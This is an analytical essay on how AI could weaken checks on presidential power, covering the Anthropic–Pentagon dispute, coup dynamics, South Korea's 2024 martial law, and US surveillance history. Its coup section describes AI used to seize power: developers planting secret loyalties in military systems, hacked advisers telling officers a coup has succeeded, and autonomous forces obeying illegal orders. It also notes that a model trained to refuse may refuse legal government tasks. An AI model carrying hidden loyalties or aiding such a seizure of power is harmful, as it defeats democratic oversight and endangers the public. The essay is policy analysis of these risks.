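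The democratic case for the theory is that federal officials make rules for millions of people who cannot vote them out. Voters can remove a president, but this gives them little control over officials he can't remove. If he is in charge of all of them, voters know whom to blame. On this view, an agency that quietly obstructs an elected president's lawful policy overrides the voters' choice.

Rozenshtein considers this a poor argument. Voters also elect Congress, and an official who follows a statute against the president's wishes may be doing what elected legislators decided. He suggests that bureaucratic friction may help prevent tyranny. But the officials who cause it are unelected, and they may obstruct a good president as readily as a bad one.

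The theory also has a moderate and a strong form. In the moderate form, the president directs her officials but must obey the law. In the strong form, as *The Unitary Executive* describes it, a president might claim the power to do whatever she thought the national interest required, including postponing the certification of the candidate who had beaten her.

Human officials help prevent the moderate form from giving a president the powers of the strong form. A president who can dismiss anyone still has to find a replacement willing to break the law, and the dismissals alert the public. If AI carried out every order, a president could have the powers of the strong form even if the courts had accepted only the moderate one.

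### AI in the federal civil service

Federal agencies' recorded uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, increased ninefold in a year, according to Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture. The Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. These figures show rapid adoption but not how many officials AI has replaced. A small pilot project and a system that summarises documents for a whole department may each count as one use.

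Rozenshtein's example of actual replacement is Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse video. Twenty people now do work that used to take 2,000. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might object. Suppose each analyst independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing an illegal operation. With 2,000 analysts, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%:

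1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

With 20 analysts it is about 2%. It could be even lower if a president chose the 20 for their loyalty.

DOGE has also used AI to manage the federal workforce. In January 2025 the administration emailed federal employees, inviting them to accept new conditions or leave, and DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. Meta couldn't have prevented this, because anyone can download and run Llama. When DOGE later asked employees what they had accomplished that week, it used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that similar software could look for dissent.

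Rozenshtein thinks AI could make public services faster and less biased, and he doesn't want the government to avoid it. The danger depends on which officials AI replaces. Replacing prosecutors, auditors or intelligence analysts could remove many more checks on a president than replacing the people who answer questions about pensions.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account of the dispute over these two restrictions is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

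In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

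On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Amodei did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The second threat implied that the government needed a model that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

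Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, as Croxton noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

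Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

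| Issue | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, because the government punished it first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
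| Result | Blocked the designation, the contractor ban and most agencies' enforcement of Trump's order | Let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The one in the Washington case also covers risks from a supplier who is not an enemy. They also disagreed about the facts. Lin relied on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals majority found that the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

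Lin and the appeals majority also assessed Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The appeals majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem.

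The appeals judges were also concerned about a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot make those contractors stop using Claude in their other work.

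On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

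### A private veto or a punishment

Supporters of the government see a company trying to control an elected government's army. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them when it needed an exception to their conditions. A missile attack might leave no time for such a call. Cotra's worry about an army that depends on AI loyal to the company that made it also supports the Pentagon's insistence on control.

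Anthropic's supporters believe the government punished a supplier for keeping limits the government had previously accepted. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, as Lin said it was free to do. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, which Anthropic said could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision overreach. She later dissented from the appeals ruling.

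The argument about a private veto justifies ending Anthropic's contract. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, because the Pentagon might otherwise depend on Claude indirectly, but it doesn't justify a ban on unrelated business. Lin has the better case on the wider penalties. The government kept negotiating after the designation and later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, which makes the claim of an intolerable danger hard to believe.

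The appeals ruling could still affect other companies. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply-chain risk. A company negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider that it could lose more than the contract if it refuses a term.

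### Whether a president could recruit an AI company

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude for anything lawful, which is a much more reasonable demand than asking for AI loyal to one person. But the government's own lawyers would usually decide first what was lawful, and courts might never hear about a secret use.

A president can choose whichever AI company is most cooperative. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic.

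Federal officials did little to slow Trump's order. The government's main purchasing agency and its personnel office acted the same day, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". This is only modest evidence about how officials would respond to a coup, because cancelling software is easy and many may have thought the order legal. The courts were a better check. Judge Lin suspended the order within a month, and the government complied with her injunction for more than five months.

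Employees of OpenAI and Google also resisted, filing a brief in support of Anthropic, their companies' competitor. A president who wanted one of these companies to build AI loyal to himself would have to worry about such employees until AI could do their jobs. Anthropic did not break with the administration entirely, and signed the White House accord four days after losing its appeal.

Anthropic's two conditions gave weaker protection than the size of the dispute suggests, because they were promises in a contract and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would probably have learned of a violation only if an official had reported one. If AI replaced the officials who might report violations, a president could break the promises with much less risk of discovery.

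### Control of companies and officials in China

A Chinese AI company could hardly have publicly refused the Party, sued it and won a partial victory, as Anthropic did against the US government. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company that refused could expect no help from courts under Party control. Chinese officials sometimes delay or evade orders from Beijing, so AI could free leaders in both countries from such resistance, but a president has more legal limits to escape. If AI let presidents escape those limits, it would narrow the difference between the two countries, though the Anthropic dispute shows that some of the limits still work.

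### Putting limits into law and into AI

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026), a former CIA officer, connects this with Trump's habit of calling AI "superior intelligence". He worries that Trump sees himself as the one person entitled to deal with that intelligence on everyone else's behalf. Cash compares this role to a pope's between God and the faithful, but warns against taking the comparison literally. Trump's vocabulary is weak evidence of a plan. His statement about guardrails is more worrying because it leaves no role for Congress or the courts.

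Rozenshtein suggests that Congress should authorise powerful AI systems before the executive branch uses them, and that emergencies should end after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He also proposes an independent inspector general for AI with access to classified systems. A president could veto these laws, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass them. A president could also interpret them narrowly.

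Like Davidson and colleagues, he wants AI that refuses illegal orders, even from the president. The appeals ruling makes such AI riskier for a company to build. A model trained to refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones by mistake, and the judges accepted Claude's refusals as part of the Pentagon's case for excluding it. A company that builds such a model may therefore lose the military as a customer, unless Congress requires military AI to refuse illegal orders.

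## Whether AI could break civilian control of the American military

American soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and military AI that refuses such orders would replace that safeguard. Civilian control means that the armed forces are subordinate to lawful elected authority. A general who overthrows a president breaks it, and so does a president who uses the army to close Congress or stay in office after losing an election. Either would need many people to carry out the orders and many more to stand aside.

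### Why coups depend on expectations

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies, as Davidson and colleagues note. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. He also interviewed officers in Ghana who had lived through several coups, and most told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side they expected to win, because choosing the losing side was dangerous for them and their soldiers.

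Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, because each officer does best by doing what he expects the others to do. Suppose ten battalions are stationed near a capital, and each commander will join a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. None will join if they all expect the coup to fail, but all ten will join if they expect it to succeed, even if every one of them privately opposes it. Plotters therefore try to seize television stations and announce that they have already won.

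A stronger side can lose for the same reason. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account of the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991. The plotters had far more force than the resistance, led by Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side spread the message that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on parliament.

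Orbach, a military historian, thinks Singh underrates the role of civilians and of beliefs about who has the right to rule. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, but the president reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Germany in 1944, both the plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. Shared beliefs about who should rule affect what officers expect of one another. This helps explain why coups are rare in established democracies, where an officer who hears of one will assume that most of his colleagues do not want to join.

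### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the 300 members demanded it, so his plan depended on keeping the Assembly from reaching 151 votes. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how individual officers and officials obstructed the plan.

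| Order | What people did | What obedient machines might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fly special forces to the Assembly | A colonel refused the helicopters entry to Seoul's airspace three times because nobody would explain their purpose | Automated air control could have let them through at once |
| Remove lawmakers from the building | One colonel told his troops to wait outside the district, and another officer responded passively | Robots could have gone in and carried people out |
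| Seize the election commission's servers | All seven lawyers in the responsible command objected | AI legal advisers loyal to Yoon could have approved it |
| Find and arrest politicians, journalists and judges | The police chief and the deputy head of intelligence did not cooperate | Surveillance software could have located many of them quickly |

The colonel's refusals delayed the helicopters' arrival by about 40 minutes, to 23:40. At about 1:00, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. If the troops had arrived at 23:00 and kept 40 of those lawmakers out, the vote would have failed.

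Orders also weakened as they passed down the chain of command. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), field commanders received instructions as vague as "occupy the National Assembly". One brigade commander decided to keep the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid civilians. A human officer can interpret a vague order cautiously, but an AI system trained to serve the president's aims might interpret it in whatever way best served those aims.

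Some of the evidence is disputed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders, ex-spy agency official testify against president* (2025) reported that the head of the special forces said Yoon told him by phone to drag the lawmakers out, and that Yoon's defence minister denied this. Another commander later withdrew similar testimony. Disobedience was also only part of the reason Yoon failed, because citizens and lawmakers barricaded the entrances. The court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 found that his plan was not very sophisticated, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon has appealed.

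The vote mattered partly because soldiers and officials could all see from it which side the others were likely to take. The troops left, and the cabinet lifted martial law before dawn. Human reluctance mattered again in January. Yoon's guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him, but less than two weeks later most of the guards stood aside. Robots loyal to Yoon would have ignored the vote and gone on guarding him.

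One part of the scheme did use drones. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for sending them into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The flights went ahead. A drone operation needs few people, so there are fewer who might object, but secrecy also helped, and the crews may have thought they were flying an ordinary mission.

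### How military AI could carry out a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could substitute for willing soldiers. In the simplest, a head of state commands autonomous forces that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Generals might allow this because they hesitate to let machines judge whether an order is legal. Current systems follow instructions and leave legality to their human operators, so if a military removed the operators without changing the systems, no one in the force would be left to object to an illegal order.

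Even robots trained to obey the law might help a president misuse the military. A president with exclusive access to better AI could use it to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept. If their makers had trained them to follow the letter of the law, a loophole that no human officer would take seriously might be enough to persuade them.

Someone outside the chain of command could instead compromise the systems. A developer might give them secret loyalties long before the army began testing them. Buying from several defence contractors would not prevent this if all the contractors used the same company's AI to design their weapons. A hacker could also compromise many weapons at once if they shared the same software flaws. He could disable the units that might resist him and use the rest, so he would not need to control the whole force.

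The last route is to build a private force in secret, which would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons. A president could use a procurement office with weak oversight to build a personal guard. The head of an AI company could build an industrial empire with robots in its factories, then switch the factories to making drones when the government tried to break the empire up. This route is the least likely in the near future because it depends on AI and robots doing nearly all the design and manufacturing.

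AI could also help a traditional coup by changing what officers expect to happen. In one hypothetical scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. The Turkish rebels couldn't control every channel through which people got their news, but plotters who controlled an adviser that nearly every officer trusted would come much closer to doing so.

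### Why a small part of the forces might suffice

A coup can succeed with few soldiers if everyone else stays out. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These were small, poor states, and French troops reversed the Gabonese coup two days later. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, at bases all over the country, and many of them could intervene.

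Partial automation would make it harder for human commanders to decide to refuse to join the plot. If five of the ten battalions in the earlier example consisted of machines certain to obey the plotter, each human commander would know that five others would join. That is enough to persuade him to join, so all five human commanders would do so. With four automated battalions, each human commander would need to expect only one other human to join.

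This assumes that commanders care only about being on the winning side. Some would refuse on principle, and the machines would still need fuel, repairs and ammunition, which people provide for now. But a president who wanted to hold a few buildings in Washington for one night might not need to resupply them.

### American safeguards and their gaps

American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and do not promise to obey the president. Enlisted soldiers do promise to obey him and their officers, but only in accordance with regulations and military law. That law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, and soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners.

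The duty to refuse unlawful orders is less useful when an order's legality depends on a disputed statute. Military courts presume that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses and is wrong may go to prison. Even reminding soldiers of the duty has become contentious. When six Democratic members of Congress did so in a video in November 2025, Trump called it seditious behaviour punishable by death. The Pentagon tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, but a federal judge blocked the attempt in February 2026.

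The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Prosecutors have almost never charged anyone under the act, and the Justice Department, which would bring the charges, answers to the president. The act also doesn't cover National Guard troops, the states' part-time soldiers, while they are under a governor's command.

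The Insurrection Act is the main exception to the ban on using federal troops to enforce the law at home. It allows a president to send troops into a state, even against the governor's wishes, if he considers that rebellion or obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law. He needs no vote in Congress, and the act sets no time limit. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Presidents have used the power well, as Eisenhower did in 1957 to protect black students entering a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had used the National Guard to keep them out.

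The main rules for autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. The directive is mainly meant to prevent accidents, such as a weapon attacking the wrong target, rather than to stop a working weapon from carrying out an illegal order. The executive branch can also rewrite the directive without Congress.

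In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego warned of the risks of any revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update was also supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This would help against hackers, disloyal companies and rogue generals, but not against a president, who is at the top of that chain.

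Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed draft law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, and that the military keep records of how it chose targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds.

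### Troops in American cities

The government tested some of these limits in 2025. On 7 June Trump took control of the California National Guard, over the governor's objections, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. He sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 Marines to the city. The administration said the troops were protecting federal officers and buildings from violence that local police had failed to control, and Trump's order described the protests as a form of rebellion. He later sent troops to Washington, citing crime, and tried to deploy them in Portland and Chicago.

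Several courts ruled against Trump. In September Judge Charles Breyer found that the Los Angeles deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, because soldiers had set up roadblocks and controlled crowds. An appeals court suspended Breyer's order while it considered the case. In Portland, Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, found the president's description of the city "untethered to the facts". On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard around Chicago. The statute he had used applies when a president cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces", and the majority thought this probably meant the military. On that reading, he would first have to show that he could lawfully use the military there.

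Trump then said he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. He did not have to withdraw it from Washington, where an appeals court had allowed the deployment to continue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed that the Chicago ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more, and they could still invoke the Insurrection Act to do so.

None of these deployments was a coup attempt, and the president's withdrawal of troops from three cities is evidence that courts still restrain him. But Breyer ruled almost three months after the first troops arrived, while South Korea's lawmakers had only a few hours to block martial law in 2024. A coup could move faster than the courts, and the first people able to stop it would be those ordered to carry it out.

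Those people obeyed in Los Angeles, but with some argument. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops there, testified that he had raised concerns about a show of force in a city park, and that a Border Patrol chief had questioned his loyalty to the country. Soldiers had also been told that a constitutional exception to the Posse Comitatus Act allowed certain kinds of policing, a theory that Breyer rejected. Most soldiers have no practical way to check such advice, so a lot depends on the lawyers who give it.

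### Dismissals of officers and lawyers

In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the navy and the top lawyers of the army and the air force. Hegseth said presidents are entitled to choose their own military advisers and that he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. Five former defense secretaries, including James Mattis, who had served under Trump, called the dismissals reckless and asked Congress to investigate.

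Presidents have the right to remove generals, and doing so sometimes protects civilian control. Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War. An army whose officers could not be removed would also be dangerous. Removing military lawyers is harder to justify on these grounds, because part of their job is to tell commanders when an order is illegal. One South Korean army corps sent no troops after its legal director said its orders were unlawful, though other corps did send troops.

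Dismissals also affect the people who keep their jobs. An officer who thinks his colleagues are afraid to object will expect fewer of them to refuse an order, and may obey for that reason. Nobody outside the military can easily measure how much these expectations have changed.

### How far American forces have automated

American forces could not carry out a coup with machines alone at the end of 2026. They have many drones but no robot infantry that could search a parliament building room by room, and people still operate, maintain and supply the drones. How much autonomy these weapons have is less clear. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

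The Pentagon wants to move much faster. In late 2025 Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of cheap drones by 2027. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy and use drones so that troops and engineers could adapt as quickly as Ukraine has. He also announced new career paths for soldiers who specialise in autonomy (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which suggests that people will play a large part in the force for some time.

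The Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, that set a 7 January deadline for sending Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander. The Pentagon wants Congress to pass a law for the command, but the memo's signatories wrote that without one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So the structure of America's autonomous forces may take shape before Congress decides who should control them.

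### Law-following AI, several suppliers and divided command

Law-following AI would refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the president, but it would need a rule for disputed cases. If it deferred to the president's lawyers whenever the law was unclear, it would offer little protection.

A short list of forbidden acts would be easier to apply. Military AI could refuse to use force against legislators, judges or election officials, and refuse to operate on American soil unless more than one branch of government authorised it. These rules would have blocked the order to enter South Korea's National Assembly, but not the drone flights over North Korea, which looked like an operation against a foreign enemy.

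The rule would also have to work nearly every time. Companies can catch much ordinary misuse by reviewing records afterwards, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a single wrong response from a military system might be catastrophic. They would keep AI out of the military until it is far more robust than the systems of 2025. If law-following AI worked and officers knew it, it would also discourage human plotters. In the example of the ten battalions, if five were certain to refuse, each human commander would have at most four possible allies, one fewer than he needs.

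Using several suppliers makes it less likely that every AI system will obey an illegal order. People differ, so some may refuse an order that others accept, but copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. Suppose that each of ten human commanders has an independent 30% chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If ten units run the same model and it has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 70%. If the units are divided among three independent models, each with a 30% chance of refusing, it is 0.7³, or about 34%. Suppliers might weaken that independence by copying one another's training methods, and they might also compete to sell the most obedient system.

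The third proposal is that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require joint approval from senior officers, and judges might also have a veto. A limit on commanders would not constrain the president unless it also applied to him. Requiring more people to approve orders might also slow the response to a surprise attack. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring joint approval only for operations inside the United States, where a coup would take place and where a foreign army is unlikely to appear without warning.

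No one knows how many systems would be too many, since that depends on how other forces could respond. The Autonomous Warfare Command makes the question more urgent. If it only trains crews and buys drones, its commander will not direct them in battle, but the Senate committee's version of a robotics command would also be responsible for their "operational employment".

Of the three, divided command at home seems the best place to start, because Congress could require it now for drones with human operators, without first solving any technical problem. It would also keep several people able to refuse orders while engineers find out whether AI can be made to follow the law reliably.

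### The army of the Chinese Communist Party

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its soldiers swear to obey the Party's leadership. A Chinese officer who refused to suppress the Party's opponents would therefore be breaking his oath, whereas an American officer would be keeping his by refusing to help a president close Congress.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The Party replaced him, other commanders led the troops in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Xu's refusal alone was not enough to stop the operation when other officers expected the army to obey. He went to prison for five years.

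China's leader, Xi Jinping, does not seem to take that obedience for granted. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the military. In January 2026 it put the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, under investigation, leaving only Xi and one other of the commission's original seven members in place. The official reasons were corruption and breaches of discipline. Corruption in the Chinese military is real, but the army's newspaper also accused Zhang of undermining Xi's authority as chairman.

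The American dismissals are much milder. The generals lost their jobs but not their freedom, and American officers can still sue, testify before Congress and criticise the president after they retire. Obedient military AI would remove a check in both countries, but the American check protects elections, while the Chinese one protects at most the Party's other leaders and, occasionally, protesters. The United States therefore has more to lose, and the gap between the two countries would narrow. It also has more to gain from the remedies, because Chinese law puts the armed forces under the Party's leadership, and a Chinese robot that faithfully followed the law would still obey the Party.

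## What the American surveillance record suggests about surveillance with AI

A president who wanted to arrest his opponents would first have to find them. South Korea's police chief and deputy head of intelligence did not help Yoon find his, but software might have. American agencies have spied on citizens' political activity for years at a time. The public eventually found out, and Congress or the courts imposed limits that usually left part of each programme running.

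### From COINTELPRO to bulk phone records

In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a series of secret operations to disrupt domestic political groups. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, get people fired and set groups against one another. In 1964 the FBI mailed Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with a letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. The programme became public because burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent them to newspapers.

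A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for 30 years, and that the FBI had once listed at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government generally has to show a special court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. The FISA court works in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

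After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without asking that court. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2008 Congress authorised much of the programme, subject to yearly court approval, and gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped.

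In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal oversight board later found no terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and the next month Congress passed a law to end it.

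### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702, the 2008 law's most important provision, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too. They can then search, without a warrant, what they have collected for an American's name or email address.

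The FBI misused these searches for years. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces the misuse to about 2016, when auditors noticed a growing number of searches that broke the rules. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI's practice violated the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems, but auditors were still finding improper searches in 2020 and 2021. These covered people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

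Many of the violations were careless. The FBI's software searched Section 702 data by default, so some staff searched it without knowing. But the court called the violations "persistent and widespread" in an April 2022 opinion, as EPIC's *Newly released FISC opinion reveals FBI misused FISA Section 702* (2023) reported. The opinion became public 13 months later.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
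|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Some of the first fall is an artefact, because the FBI began removing duplicates from its count in 2022 and up to 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned victims of a single Russian hacking operation, according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The later decline followed reforms. Staff now have to choose to include Section 702 data, get a supervisor or lawyer to approve a search for an American, and have every such search audited. In the first year after Congress made the approvals and audits compulsory, 98.66% of the audited searches complied.

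That figure comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which had earlier reviewed the phone records. The staff also defend the programme's value, noting that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it in 2025. The board had earlier judged the programme a poor tool for repressing dissent at home because agencies may not target anyone inside the United States. Another limit is that the FBI receives messages from only about 3% of the targets.

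But auditors can check only the searches they know about. Goitein (2026), a critic of warrantless searches, told Congress in January that the FBI had not tracked all of its searches, so the true number could be much higher. The Justice Department shut down a tool that some staff had used to filter messages without following the rules for searches. According to the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants tighter limits, the FISA court reportedly found in March 2026 that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had their own. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the court's opinion, told colleagues that it describes serious abuses (Wyden 2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it had not done so by early December.

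Oversight has also weakened. Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member, too few to vote on its own staff's report. In March 2025 the FBI told its internal audit office that the office would lose its separate status and its assistant director. Meanwhile, FBI searches for politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar people or groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of these searches may have been made to warn victims of foreign hackers, but the public cannot tell whether they were.

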